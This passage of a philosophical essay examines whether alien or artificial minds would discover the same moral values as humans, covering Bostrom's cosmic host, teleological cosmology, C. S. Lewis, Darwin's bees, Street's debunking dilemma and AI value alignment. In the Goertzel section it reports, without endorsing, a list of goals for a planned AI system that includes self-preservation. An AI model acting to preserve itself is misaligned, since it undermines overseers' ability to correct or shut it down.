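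The arguments so far have assumed that the agents meet. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) extends the idea of shared norms to the whole of existence. Bostrom uses "cosmic host" for the being or beings, whatever they are, whose preferences and agreements prevail on the largest scale. They might be civilisations the size of galaxies, superintelligent machines, the creators of a simulation we live in, or gods. Bostrom thinks there probably is a cosmic host, partly because an infinite or extremely large universe would likely contain many advanced civilisations.

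Bostrom suggests several ways in which different societies could come to share norms. Advanced societies might develop towards the same values, whatever values they started with. Societies that met could negotiate norms, as countries negotiated the Geneva Conventions. Those that never met might still predict what others would do and adjust their own conduct to match. Bostrom allows that none of this may happen, and that societies may ignore or fight one another.

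Distance makes ordinary retaliation very slow. If two civilisations are 1,000 light years apart, one that cheats will not face retaliation for 2,000 years. Suppose each round of the exchange takes that long, with the same payoffs as before. For the weight on the next round to reach 0.5, each civilisation would have to discount the future by at most about 0.035% a year. Even if both were perfectly patient, a yearly risk of collapse above about one in 2,900 would make cheating the better choice. Prediction avoids the delay, but it would require a civilisation to know a great deal about minds it had never encountered.

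If there are cosmic norms, they are external to us in the sense that no human opinion made them and all of us could be wrong about them. But they wouldn't be stance-independent, because they would depend on what the members of the host want or have agreed, and could change if those members changed their minds. Similarly, a tourist in Japan has to drive on the left whatever she thinks about it, but only because the Japanese have a rule, which they could change.

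Bostrom gives several reasons why we might have to respect such norms. One is prudence, since the host may be able to help or harm us. Another is that morality may partly consist of cosmic norms, or of an idealised version of them. We might also owe the host deference for ordinary moral reasons. If everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment wants the window open, you may have a duty to leave it open even if you are strong enough to shut it. But this duty comes from a principle about respecting other people's wishes, and Bostrom's example gives someone who doubts that principle no reason to accept it.

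Bostrom's remaining reason is that, if there are objective moral truths, beings that surpass us in almost every other field would probably know more about them than we do. He sees no reason to expect our species to be unusually good at finding them. Of his reasons, only this one suggests that the host could lead us to stance-independent values. Its members' agreement would be good evidence about those values only if they had reached their views independently and were trying to find the truth. A treaty between them would show only what they were willing to accept.

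It's also hard to know what the norms would require. *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* suggests that they might have a simple summary, such as "Loving kindness", that anyone could understand. But norms reached by bargaining would depend on who had influence. Bostrom lists several possible voting rules, including one vote for each civilisation and one for each joule of energy. If ten civilisations wanted to protect weaker species, and an eleventh with 99% of the energy wanted those species' planets, the first rule would protect them and the second would not. Bostrom argues that we shouldn't insist on whichever rule seems fairest to us. That is probably prudent, but a human who followed this advice might obey norms that had little to do with kindness.

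### Stable rules and moral authority

Suppose the two minds with telescopes have a custom that allows the stronger one to cheat every second year. The weaker must always be honest, and if either breaks the custom, both will cheat forever. At a weight of 0.9, the weaker mind still does best to obey. In a year when both are supposed to be honest, obeying is worth about 15.8 to it and cheating is worth 14. In a year when the other may cheat, obeying is worth about 14.2 and refusing only 10. The stronger mind has even less reason to break the custom. So the custom is stable, although the stronger mind gets an average of 4 a year and the weaker gets 1.5.

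Hardly anyone would say that the weaker mind has a moral duty to accept this unfair custom just because neither side can gain by refusing. Bostrom suggests that if the function of morality is to make social life more efficient, we could reject a norm that fell far short of doing so. But the unfair custom does this quite well, producing 5.5 a year in total, compared with 6 when both are always honest and 2 when both always cheat. To explain what is wrong with the custom, we have to say that it matters how the gains are divided, and we can't infer that from the custom's stability.

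A stable rule can still affect what we ought to do. Where everyone drives on the left, it is wrong to drive on the right because you might kill somebody. The custom determines which side is dangerous, but the act is wrong because people's lives matter, and they would matter just as much without the custom. A realist could accept everything game theorists say about cooperation and add that some stable rules are also just. She would need another argument to show that the minds living under those rules can tell which rules are just.

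Bostrom, too, asks what happens to the weak if the powerful have most influence over moral norms. He replies that norms protecting the weak can still arise, for instance when some powerful people are altruistic or when one elite needs popular support against another. Both have happened in human history. But the first requires someone who already cares about the weak, and the second requires the weak to have some support to offer. A hen can't retaliate against a farmer or ally with his rivals. If he cares only about his own gains, he has no reason in a repeated game to spare her pain unless it affects her egg production. People who object to how he treats her think that her pain matters even though she can't retaliate, and a society of minds could cooperate perfectly without recognizing that it does.

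## Purpose and natural law in the universe itself

If the hen's pain matters whether or not any society of minds agrees, something other than agreement must make it matter. On the most literal version of moral realism, value or purpose belongs to the universe itself. Bostrom's cosmic host could change its norms by changing its mind, but a purpose of this kind would stay the same whatever anyone thought.

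Even if the universe had a purpose, a mind would have to detect it and have some reason to adopt it. In *The Absurd* (1971), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined us learning that other creatures had bred the human race for food. We would then know our purpose, but Nagel thought this would not give our lives meaning. Nor would it give us a reason to serve that purpose.

### A universe that exists because it is good

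The philosopher John Leslie takes Plato's Form of the Good almost literally. In *Value and Existence* (1979), he argues that the universe exists because it ought to. He starts by asking why anything exists. A god can't be the whole answer, because a god would also need explaining. Leslie therefore looks for something that would be true even if nothing existed. Arithmetic qualifies, but the fact that two and two make four doesn't create anything. Ethical facts qualify too. If there were nothing, it would still be fortunate that there was no world of creatures in endless agony, and there would still be a need for a good world. Leslie suggests that this need was enough to bring a good world about, without anyone acting on it.

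In *The Miracle of Theism* (1982), Mackie objected that we know of no case in which a need has itself created something. A village that needs a well, for example, can go without one until somebody digs it. Leslie accepts that it isn't logically necessary for ethical needs to create anything, but points out that it is logically possible. That possibility is little reason to believe his view unless every other explanation of the universe is worse.

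The universe has also contained many harmful things, such as smallpox. Leslie replies that goods can conflict. For example, a world with regular laws may be worth having even though those laws also allow viruses. But if he is right, the bodiless mind can't learn what is good by listing what exists. The list would include both smallpox and friendship, and the mind would already have to know which was good for its own sake.

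Leslie has less trouble explaining why a mind should adopt the universe's purpose, because on his view that purpose is that good things should exist. Anyone who knows that something is good has a reason to want it, whether or not goodness created the world.

### Laws that favour minds

In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), Nagel argues that physics and natural selection, as we now understand them, can't explain why there are conscious creatures that reason and recognise value. He is an atheist, so he doesn't appeal to a designer, but he finds it hard to believe that such creatures are an accident. He proposes that some laws of nature may be teleological, meaning they favour whatever leads towards a certain outcome.

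Under ordinary laws, the present state of things determines how likely each next step is. These laws might give a molecule an equal chance of folding in either of two ways, only one of which is a step towards life. A teleological law might raise the chance of that fold to 60%, without anybody intending it. Such a law could operate only if the ordinary laws left some things undetermined.

A mind could detect a bias of this size. Without a bias, a chemist who watched 10,000 of these molecules would expect about 5,000 to fold each way, and chance could not plausibly explain 6,000 folding the same way. No experiment has found such an excess, and Nagel doesn't claim one has. His case depends on what he thinks ordinary science can't explain. The philosopher Elliott Sober, reviewing the book, objected that a remarkable event need not have been likely. Sober thinks Beethoven's existence was both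 remarkable and a fluke, and he would accept the same about consciousness if scientists told him so.

If Nagel is right, the laws that led to us probably also favour minds elsewhere that can recognise value, which would support both the access claim and the breadth claim. But a tendency in nature doesn't give anyone a reason to assist it. For example, closed systems tend towards disorder under the second law of thermodynamics, yet hardly anyone concludes that we ought to increase disorder.

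In *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* (2023), Philip Goff, a philosopher at Durham University, argues that several numbers in physics are what they are because they allow a universe that contains things of great value. One is the fraction of hydrogen's mass that becomes energy when it fuses into helium, which is about 0.007. On a common estimate, if the force that binds atomic nuclei had been weak enough to make this fraction 0.006, the universe would have contained only hydrogen, and if the fraction had been 0.008, hardly any hydrogen would have survived to form water.

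He argues from probability. Suppose numbers suitable for life have a 1 in a million chance of arising by accident, and a 1 in 10 chance if something selects them for their value. Someone who initially gave such selection a 1 in 10,000 chance should then be about 91% confident of it.

This calculation treats accident as the only alternative explanation. Another is that there are enormously many universes in which these numbers differ. Some of them would then allow life, and living things would find themselves only in those. Goff compares people who reason this way to someone who walks into a casino, sees a woman roll one double six after another, and concludes that the building must be full of other players. He objects that other players would not make her luck more likely. His critics reply that the visitor could have walked in on a losing player, but nobody could observe a universe without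 life. Philosophers still disagree about who is right.

Even if Goff is right, we would learn very little from the numbers about what the purpose is. The same physics that allows people also allows stars and beetles. If something had selected the numbers for the beauty of the stars, they might have been just as likely to suit life as if it had selected them for conscious creatures. In that case, finding that they suit life would not favor either purpose. We have to judge that conscious creatures are valuable before we can conclude that the purpose has to do with them. The bodiless mind might learn from physics that the universe had a purpose, and then have to use the values it already had to guess what that purpose was.

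Goff thinks there is too much suffering for the purpose to belong to a loving and all-powerful God. He takes seriously the idea that the universe is a conscious mind that aims at good outcomes but can't break its own physical laws. He also thinks our lives have more meaning if we contribute to its good purposes. This is plausible, but only because he assumes the purposes are good, unlike those of the human-breeders. Our reason to help then comes from that goodness, and we would have that reason even if the universe had no purpose.

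### Extraterrestrial life and a purpose that excludes us

Leslie, Nagel and Goff all leave room for humans to be among the things that matter. In *The ethics of ET*, Mulgan describes a universe that has a purpose to which humans are irrelevant. If there is a God in such a universe, God cares about what matters, but not about humans. Mulgan calls this view ananthropocentric purposivism and defended it in his book *Purpose in the Universe* (2015).

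Religious philosophers have argued that humans matter because the universe follows regular mathematical laws, as if someone had designed it for its inhabitants to understand. As far as we know, only humans can understand it, so we seem to be essential to the plan. Human suffering is evidence against this view. Mulgan thinks the discovery of life elsewhere would shift the balance of evidence against it, because the universe might then exist for other minds, perhaps ones far wiser than we could ever be.

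Mulgan also argues that such a discovery would support the kind of moral realism that says moral facts are not facts of natural science. If life began independently in two places within the tiny region we have explored, it must have begun in a vast number of places. We should then expect at least one civilisation to have visited us or changed the galaxy in ways we could see, yet we see nothing. Physicists call this the Fermi paradox. Mulgan sorts the many proposed solutions into four groups: life is rare, intelligence is rare, intelligent species cannot spread through the galaxy, or they choose not to.

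The last solution has a weakness. It requires every species able to spread to decide against it, whatever its evolutionary history, because a single ambitious species, or one rebellious group within it, could break the silence. Mulgan thinks objective values could explain why they would all do so. Perhaps no species can control nature on a large scale for long without understanding the universe well enough to discover these values, and perhaps the discovery changes what any rational being wants. He suggests that advanced species might even converge on belief in God.

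Finding microbes under the ice of a distant moon would give this only modest support. Suppose someone gives the four solutions above chances of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, in that order. The microbes rule out the first, so she should raise the other three in proportion, to 50% for intelligence being rare, 33% for capable species being unable to spread, and 17% for every capable species choosing silence. Universal silence has become more likely, but it is still the least likely of the three. Mulgan claims only that the discovery would raise the probability of his kind of realism, which is correct if objective values are the best explanation of a universal choice.

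The weakest part of Mulgan's argument is the connection between controlling nature and knowing what is good. A species would need a great deal of physics and engineering to build a power station around a star, but it isn't clear which of its calculations false beliefs about value would upset. Mulgan admits that humans already have radio and nuclear weapons without agreeing about ethics. He answers that a civilisation has to last a very long time before anyone is likely to notice it. A civilisation might need good institutions to last that long, but those institutions could be the stable rules of a repeated game and not depend on objective values.

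The values would also have to be unusual. If advanced species wanted as much welfare as possible, they would fill the galaxy with happy beings, and we would see them. We see none, so Mulgan suggests that advanced species may prefer to contemplate the universe without interfering, or to live at the edge of a black hole and make themselves as complex as possible. They may even have concluded that nothing is worth doing. From Earth, we could not tell whether they had found the true values or given up on values.

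On this view the existence claim is true, and every mind above a certain level of understanding comes to know the values and act on them. This is more agreement than most realists hope for. But the match claim is false. Human love and parenthood may have no place among the values, and we might be unable to learn what the values are because we are below that level of understanding.

### Lewis's Tao

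The writer C. S. Lewis also thought that value belongs to reality itself, but the values he described were much more recognisably human. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he borrowed the Chinese word Tao for an objective moral law that he believed all the great civilisations had recognised. He collected examples in an appendix under eight headings, which include kindness to people in general, special duties to one's own family and country, duties to parents and ancestors, and duties to children and posterity. Under justice, he put sexual justice first. He quoted a Babylonian list of sins that includes approaching a neighbour's wife, and an ancient Hindu list of duties that includes marrying and having children.

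Lewis's appendix comes closer than anything else in this debate to describing a cosmic law that covers sex and child-rearing. But it is weak evidence that the law is cosmic, because Lewis chose the quotations for their agreement and they all come from humans, as do the records of Curry's 60 societies. Carlsmith notes that Lewis meant the quotations to illustrate the law, not to prove that it exists.

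Lewis's account of how people come to know the Tao would also exclude many minds. He thought nobody reaches it by reason alone. Adults must first train a child to feel affection and disgust at the right things, and once the child is old enough to reason, it will recognise the reasons for those feelings. The bodiless mind was never a child, and nobody trained its feelings, if it has any. It could read every quotation in the appendix and still know only what humans have approved of. Lewis also held that only people who already grasp the spirit of the Tao have the authority to revise it, so an outsider's argument might be dismissed even if it were better.

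Lewis feared what would happen if people stopped believing in the Tao just as science gave them the power to design their descendants' values. He compared teachers who believe in the Tao to old birds teaching young ones to fly. A Roman father who believes that it is noble to die for one's country is passing on something he takes to be true. If he teaches this only because he finds it useful for his son to believe it, he is more like a poultry-keeper, who shapes his birds for purposes they know nothing about. Lewis concluded that rule can avoid being tyranny only if people believe in objective value.

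Carlsmith calls Lewis's book "often quite philosophically sloppy". His best objection is that even if the absence of objective morality would have terrible consequences, that is no evidence that objective morality exists. He also thinks Lewis uses the idea of tyranny too broadly. Suppose you can create either Alice, who will want only paperclips, or Bob, who will love joy and beauty and be glad you created him. If you choose Bob, you decide what he will care about, but you don't enslave him, because nobody has overruled any wish of his and he can think for as long as he likes before he acts. Changing Alice's mind against her will, after she existed, would be different.

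Despite these objections, Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that Lewis is right. He thinks the biggest problem for moral realism is explaining how we could know the moral facts, but he sees a similar problem with mathematics and consciousness, and few people conclude that there are no truths about those. If there is a Tao, he wants us to be able to notice it. He also accepts that someone who denies objective values has trouble explaining how teaching a child differs from conditioning one, since a young child has no settled values for its teachers to respect. That difficulty is a good reason to want Lewis's law to exist, but the law wouldn't help a mind that can't detect it.

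### Joy, growth and choice

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2004) looks for universal values in the behaviour of complex systems. An attractor is a pattern that a system tends to settle into from many starting points, as a marble released anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. Goertzel suggests that some ethical principles are "universal attractors", which arise in many systems and situations. He says this doesn't make them logically correct, but in a sense they follow from the universe.

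On this account, a mind could detect the values by studying many complex systems and seeing which principles recur. But their recurrence wouldn't give it much reason to adopt them. Parasites have evolved many times, and nobody infers from this that it is good to live at someone else's expense. Goertzel thinks that ethical reasoning has to end in a non-rational choice of principles. He leaves open what happens if two attractors conflict.

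His own principles are joy, growth and choice. In *Joy, Growth and Choice* (2009), he defines growth as the creation of new patterns out of old ones, and joy as the feeling of increasing unity and order. Choice is the only one of the three that requires individual minds. In 2004, he started with happiness alone and added growth to rule out a universe of pure bliss with no thought in it. He then added choice because a mind that wanted only happiness and growth might well replace humans, since they are not very happy.

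This protects us less than it seems to, because when two beings' choices conflict, Goertzel favors the choice that will produce more happiness and growth overall. If a couple wanted to keep their house because their children were growing up in it, and a much greater mind wanted to turn the same matter into something happier and more inventive, then by his rule the couple should lose the house.

### Mickey Mouse and the Cosmos

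In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), Goertzel criticises the view of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the risks of advanced AI. The "Scary Idea" is that anyone who builds such an AI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably bring about the end of the human race. According to Goertzel, its supporters assume, among other things, that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans. He finds this fairly plausible but isn't convinced. He suggests that great intelligence may tend to bring a sense of connectedness with the universe, which would discourage a mind from crushing other conscious beings, though he is no more certain of this than of the opposite.

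His uncertainty is reasonable, because someone can feel connected to a thing without being kind to it. A farmer may feel deeply connected to his land and everything that lives on it, and still kill a hen for dinner.

Two years later, Goertzel debated the subject with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute. Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, consider a machine that wants to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Both men usually defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are, so by that definition the machine could be extremely intelligent. (The formal case for this belongs with the orthogonality thesis.) Goertzel still felt that the goal was stupid and "somehow out of harmony with the Cosmos".

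Muehlhauser replied that he didn't know what this phrase meant. The machine's goal is of course stupid by the standard of Goertzel's own goals, but this doesn't show that the machine is making a mistake. Muehlhauser then dropped the word "stupid" and asked whether the machine would decide to change its goal. He thought this unlikely, because the machine would have the same reason to refuse as someone who cares about babies has to refuse Sekatskaya's Psychopathy Pill.

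In March, Goertzel roughly defined what he meant by calling the goal of Mickey Mouses everywhere "out of sync with the Cosmos". He thought a highly intelligent system that could interact freely with the world and revise its main goals in light of experience would be very unlikely to end up with that goal. He also doubted that explicit goals alone could drive any real intelligence, since pursuing them takes so much computation. He thought other processes would influence what it did, and it might drift away from some goals and towards others. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this. Muehlhauser dropped the subject the next day and left readers to draw their own conclusions, so he never responded to the definition.

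The definition is an improvement because someone could in principle test it by letting many self-revising minds develop and recording what they came to want. But almost any specific goal would fail the test. If a thousand such minds revised their goals for a million years, it is very unlikely that even one would end up wanting above all to raise a particular girl called Alice. By this standard, her mother's main purpose is as far out of sync with the Cosmos as the machine's. Goertzel might reply that her purpose belongs to a broader type that many minds would share, such as caring for others. But the Mickey Mouse goal also belongs to broader types, such as a love of order.

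Goertzel doesn't claim that the values of the cosmos would include family life. Goertzel (2002) suggests that protecting children is a basic human value because mammals have to look after their young, and he doesn't expect an AI with a very different design to arrive at our particular moral rules by itself. In *Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs* (2015), he lists eight goals for an AI system he was helping to build: joy, growth, choice, continuity, novelty, two goals about pleasing humans, and self-preservation. Courtship and parenthood are not on the list, and such a system would have a reason to support them only because they please humans or other conscious beings. Goertzel calls our drives towards sex and reproduction "archaic evolved goals" and describes romantic love as one way culture has worked around them.

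In another post from the same year, he says he suspects that nearly all superintelligent minds would converge on joy, growth and choice in some abstract form. He adds that these values would probably be compatible with many ways of life that we would find abhorrent, so even with this convergence, he doesn't expect a close match with human values.

There is also some reason to doubt that Goertzel found these values in the universe, since he says the goals he lists for the AI closely match his own values. Lewis also believed he was describing something in the nature of reality, but he found duties to parents and children and a rule against sleeping with a neighbour's wife.

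## Darwin's bees and whether evolution tracks moral truth

Lewis counted special duties to one's family among the values that every great civilisation recognised. More than seventy years earlier, the English naturalist Charles Darwin had suggested in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that such duties depend on what kind of animal we are. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

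Darwin did expect such creatures to have a conscience, because he thought any animal with strong social instincts would inevitably acquire one once its intellect was about as developed as ours. He argued that hunger is strong but brief and hard to recall afterwards, while the wish for company and approval is always present. An animal that remembers snatching food from a companion will therefore feel dissatisfied, because a lasting instinct gave way to a brief one, and will think it ought to have acted differently. What it feels it ought to do depends on its instincts. Darwin compared this to the sense of beauty, which various animals have although they admire very different things. If he was right, many social minds would have a conscience but might agree on little about what they ought to do.

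### Why a worker bee kills her brothers

Darwin thought that bees kill their relatives for the good of the hive. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton gave a more exact account of how animals treat their relatives. A gene that makes an animal help a relative can spread even if the animal has fewer offspring as a result, because the relative may carry copies of the same gene. According to Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours the help when

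*rB* > *C*,

where *B* is the number of extra offspring the relative has, *C* is the number the helper loses, and *r* is their relatedness. This is roughly the chance that the relative has inherited a copy of any given gene of the helper's. It is ½ for human brothers and sisters, so a person who gives up one child must enable a sibling to have more than two.

Relatedness is different in bees because a male develops from an unfertilised egg, so he has no father and only one set of genes. Two sisters with the same parents therefore get identical genes from their father, and have an even chance of getting the same copy of any given gene from their mother. Their relatedness is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. A brother has none of the father's genes, so a worker's relatedness to him is ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = ¼.

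Male bees, or drones, eat honey and do hardly any work. Suppose that killing one saves enough honey for the hive to raise *b* extra young queens, and that a queen and a drone would leave equally many offspring. Selection then favours killing him if ¾*b* is more than ¼, or *b* is more than a third. Real honeybee queens mate with many males, which makes the workers less closely related. With ten fathers who contribute equally, the average relatedness between sisters is 0.3, and *b* must be more than about 0.83. But by autumn, when workers drive the drones out to die, a drone has almost no chance of mating. If his prospects have fallen to a hundredth of what they were, *b* need only be more than about 0.008. None of these figures depends on whether it is wrong to kill one's brother.

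### What Cobbe and Sidgwick replied

Frances Power Cobbe, an Irish writer and campaigner for women's rights, reviewed Darwin's book in 1871. She accepted evolution and had no objection to duties that vary with circumstances. In a world where nobody needed food, there would be no duty to feed the hungry, but benevolence would still be right. Similarly, we can use geometry to find the area of a triangle, but not to find out which fields are triangular. Cobbe thought the hive was different, because she couldn't see how benevolence could ever require the workers to kill the drones. Darwin seemed to be claiming that moral principles themselves could have been the reverse of ours.

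Morality would then be what Cobbe called a "provincial prejudice", in a passage that Lillehammer quotes in *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man*. She imagined better-informed people on Mars smiling at it. She also told Darwin that if people generally accepted his theory, it would sound "the knell of the virtue of mankind". Cobbe recalled that he smiled at her fanaticism, but she still held that view in 1883, the year after his death.

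Darwin replied that Cobbe had overlooked that bees acquired their instincts for the good of the community. He defined that good as rearing as many individuals as possible in full health and vigour, with all their faculties perfect. In *The Theory of Evolution in its Application to Practice* (1876), Sidgwick objected that this standard would put all equally numerous species roughly on a par and would make a high birth rate more important than the finest moral and intellectual gifts.

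The standard causes another problem for Darwin. Sidgwick had suggested in a review that a superior bee would find a milder way to control the population. Darwin doubted it, because many human societies had practised female infanticide. Lillehammer points out that if the good of the community justifies what the bees do, it also justifies infanticide wherever infanticide serves the community, a conclusion Darwin would probably not have accepted.

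Sidgwick thought the dispute about origins had little bearing on ethics. Every moral principle that anyone has held, true or false, must have developed out of something more primitive, so we can't judge whether a principle is true from the fact that it developed this way. He also saw no reason to distrust only our moral faculty. All our faculties developed gradually, including the ones we use to study evolution, and if that discredited them, we would have no reason to believe in evolution either. Sidgwick added that people discovered higher mathematics long after they had moral beliefs, yet it is among the most secure knowledge we have.

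Lillehammer thinks this misses the point. The problem is that a different history could easily have given us very different and abominable moral beliefs, not that our beliefs have a history at all. An intelligent bee that thought two enemies plus two enemies made three would soon be in trouble, whereas one that thought it should kill its brothers would do very well.

Sidgwick could answer that the basic principles of ethics are necessary truths that reason can discover. Creatures that believed in killing their brothers would simply have failed to discover them, and this would no more discredit our ethics than a species that couldn't count would discredit our arithmetic. This is a good answer if we already know which species has failed. But a philosopher in the hive could accept Sidgwick's principle that everyone's good matters equally and still kill the drones, because she thinks the hive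 gains more than they lose. To show her she is wrong, we would need to agree with her about what is good for a bee or a hive.

### Street's dilemma

Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) turned this worry into an argument against stance-independent value. She starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value, such as staying alive, returning favours and putting their own children before strangers. Selection may have shaped our moral beliefs indirectly, by producing feelings and inclinations from which people later formed those beliefs.

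A realist then has to explain how this influence is related to the truth about value. If there is no relation, Street says, we are like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides determine the boat's course, and who might get there, but only by luck. A realist may reply that we can correct the course by reflecting. But when we reflect, we test some of our values against others, and selection has influenced those too. *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking* also rejects the idea that realists can give moral reflection an independent foundation.

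The other possibility is that selection led us towards the truth, because ancestors who could recognise moral truths survived better than those who couldn't. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. Its rival, the adaptive link account, is that moral beliefs helped our ancestors by making them do useful things, whether or not the beliefs were true. The belief that fire burns was useful because fire does burn, and anyone who believed otherwise would have got hurt. But we can explain why it was useful to believe that parents should feed their children without assuming that the belief is true, since children who eat are more likely to survive.

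Street thinks the adaptive link account is the better explanation because it is simpler and because the tracking account doesn't make clear why knowing a moral truth would help anybody reproduce. The adaptive link account also explains more. It predicts, for example, that people will tend to favour their own group over outsiders. A realist who thinks this tendency is a moral mistake can hardly explain it by saying our ancestors were good at recognising moral truths.

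Debunking arguments of this kind don't show that our moral beliefs are false. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain this with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true (one species of baobab is native to Australia), but you should stop relying on it until you have looked for evidence.

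Street concludes that we should give up stance-independence and keep moral knowledge, since it is no surprise that we can find out what follows from our own values. But the same would be true of the hive's workers. Each species would be right about what it had reason to do, so neither would have a mistake to correct.

Her empirical premise is open to some doubt. English-speaking countries went from tolerating slavery to abhorring it in far too few generations for natural selection to explain the change. *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism* argues that we don't yet have the evidence to tell whether the true history of morality would debunk it. But it also suggests that this uncertainty may itself be a reason for scepticism. For example, if you knew that your belief about baobabs came from either a pill or a botany book, but not which, you would still want to check it.

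### The replies from a third factor

Some realists think evolution could have led us to true moral beliefs even if none of our ancestors detected a moral truth. Two clocks can agree without affecting each other if the same person set them both. Similarly, a third factor might explain both why we hold certain moral beliefs and why those beliefs are true.

Enoch, who invented the shmagent, suggests in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) that the third factor is the value of survival. Selection favoured beliefs that led our ancestors to do what helped them survive and reproduce. If survival is generally good, many of those beliefs will be true. Evolution would then have given us roughly the right starting points, and reasoning could improve on them. Enoch accepts that we would still be somewhat lucky that evolution pushed us towards something good, but much less lucky than Street thinks realists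 need us to be.

In *Robust Ethics* (2014), the philosopher Erik Wielenberg appeals instead to our mental abilities. Suppose that having certain abilities, such as the ability to reason, gives a creature rights. Anyone who believes "I have rights" must have those abilities, so the belief is true whatever caused it. Natural selection may have produced this belief because creatures that regard themselves as off limits to attackers are more likely to defend themselves. It may also have led them to think the same of their relatives and allies.

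Enoch has to assume that survival is good, and Wielenberg has to assume that creatures who can reason have rights. Street objects that these are among the beliefs whose reliability is in doubt. Similarly, the person who took the pill can't reassure himself by arguing that baobabs are native to Australia, that the pill made him believe this, and that the pill therefore produces true beliefs.

A realist can reply that any defense of our faculties has to rely on some of them. For example, nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without eventually using their senses. This is a fair reply to someone who demands a proof that assumes nothing, but vision has support that moral belief lacks. A bat using sound and a person using sight both avoid the same tree, whereas the two species in Darwin's example are equally good at surviving but disagree about whether it is right to kill their brothers.

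A philosopher in the hive could also use Enoch's argument. She could say that the survival of the hive is good, that selection gave her beliefs which promote it, and that her belief in killing drones is therefore probably true. Suppose 100 intelligent species reason this way and hold ten incompatible moralities, ten species to each. At most ten species can be right, so at least 90 have used the argument to reach false conclusions. We would need some other reason to think we were among the ten.

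Wielenberg can at least explain why the workers are wrong. If their brothers can reason, they have rights, and killing them violates those rights. But that doesn't mean anyone in the hive will discover this. Each worker could correctly believe that she has rights without ever suspecting that her brothers have them too.

### Rape on Andromeda

Michael Ruse, a philosopher of biology, raised a similar question about sexual ethics in his essay "Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?". Ruse agrees with Cobbe that an evolutionary explanation of conscience undermines its claim to objectivity, but unlike her he accepts the explanation. He thinks morality is an adaptation that makes us cooperate, and that it works because we wrongly take it to be objective. In 1986 he and the biologist Edward O. Wilson wrote that it is easy to imagine aliens who regard cannibalism, incest and the killing of parents as highly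 moral. On this view, whether Andromedans would condemn rape depends on how they reproduce and which rules helped their ancestors.

Some biological differences would not count against moral realism. If Andromedans released their eggs and sperm into the sea, as many corals do, they would not have sex, so none of them could force it on another. Cobbe could say that the principle against forcing people still held there but never applied to sex.

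The difficult case is a species whose members can refuse sex and suffer when others force it on them, but who all, including the victims, believe that forcing it is permissible. A realist will say that forced sex is wrong there too. Ruse can condemn it by human standards, but on his view the Andromedans have not overlooked any moral fact. The case is plausible, since English law did not recognise rape within marriage as a crime until 1991. That law changed partly because women objected to it, which may encourage a realist to think that the victims on Andromeda would eventually see what was wrong. But human victims could appeal to other moral beliefs, such as the belief that a person's body is her own, and we can't assume that Andromedans would share them.

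Kracher (2006), in *Meta-Humans and Metanoia*, warns against relying on aliens invented in a sentence or two. He thinks aliens can help in a moral argument only if we know enough about their lives to understand their choices, and only if they could exist in a universe like ours. He criticises C. S. Lewis's novels about aliens without original sin because he doesn't think evolution could have produced such aliens. The Andromedans don't yet meet either condition. We would have to know, for instance, whether a species whose members treated one another like this could cooperate well enough to develop language and science.

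### Pair bonds and moral knowledge

Wielenberg has a similar doubt about Street's examples. Street asks what we would value if we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs they didn't father, or like bonobos, which have sex with many partners. Wielenberg replies that lions and bonobos have no nuclear families. He cites the primatologist Frans de Waal, who thinks the bond between a man and a woman sets us apart from other apes more than anything else and is essential to human reproductive success. Wielenberg takes this as some evidence that a species that makes moral judgements as we do must have evolved very differently from lions or bonobos. He thinks social insects are so unlike us that it is hard to tell whether the laws of nature would allow a moral species of that kind.

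Utopia or Dystopia's *Would AI and Aliens be moral in a godless universe?* links this argument to the length of human childhood. Children take years to learn what they need to know, so they depend on their parents and on alloparents (other adults who help raise them). On the essay's reading of Wielenberg, people came to recognise moral truths because they lived this way. If so, creatures born with all the knowledge they needed might never discover that rape is wrong.

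The essay objects that humans might in that case be the only species in the universe that can perceive moral truth. This would put us back at the centre of things, where astronomers placed us before Copernicus. An artificial mind that learned a skill could copy it straight into other fully grown minds, with no childhood or family. The essay expresses the hope that moral truths are more like mathematical truths, which very different creatures can discover.

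The objection doesn't refute Wielenberg, since only one species could know something, but it does show a drawback of his reply to Street. If many evolutionary paths lead to moral judgement, some of them probably lead to judgements very different from ours, and we have to explain why ours are the reliable ones. If only paths like ours lead to it, we have fewer rival judgements to worry about, but also less reason to expect other minds to agree with us. The more Wielenberg relies on this second possibility to defend our moral knowledge, the more he weakens the breadth claim.

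There is also some reason to doubt that family life leads to moral truth. Meerkats share the care of their young, but a dominant female will often kill the pups of her subordinates. Gibbons and many birds form lasting pairs without, as far as we know, making moral judgements. Explaining human moral knowledge therefore requires something besides family life, such as language or the ability to reason, and other kinds of mind might have that without having families. Sailors had practical reasons to study the stars, but people who never go to sea can learn astronomy. Similarly, even if parents were the first to notice that a helpless creature's needs matter, minds that have never raised young might be able to notice it too.

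### Minds that evolution did not shape

A designed mind might seem a better judge of these questions than we are, because it has no relatives to favour and no ancestors who competed for mates. An example from Dale and Saad, who write about how to give AI systems appropriate values, partly supports this. If people tend to exclude digital minds from moral concern only because of the kinds of cooperation that were possible for our ancestors, we should distrust that tendency, and a machine that never had it would have one less prejudice to overcome.

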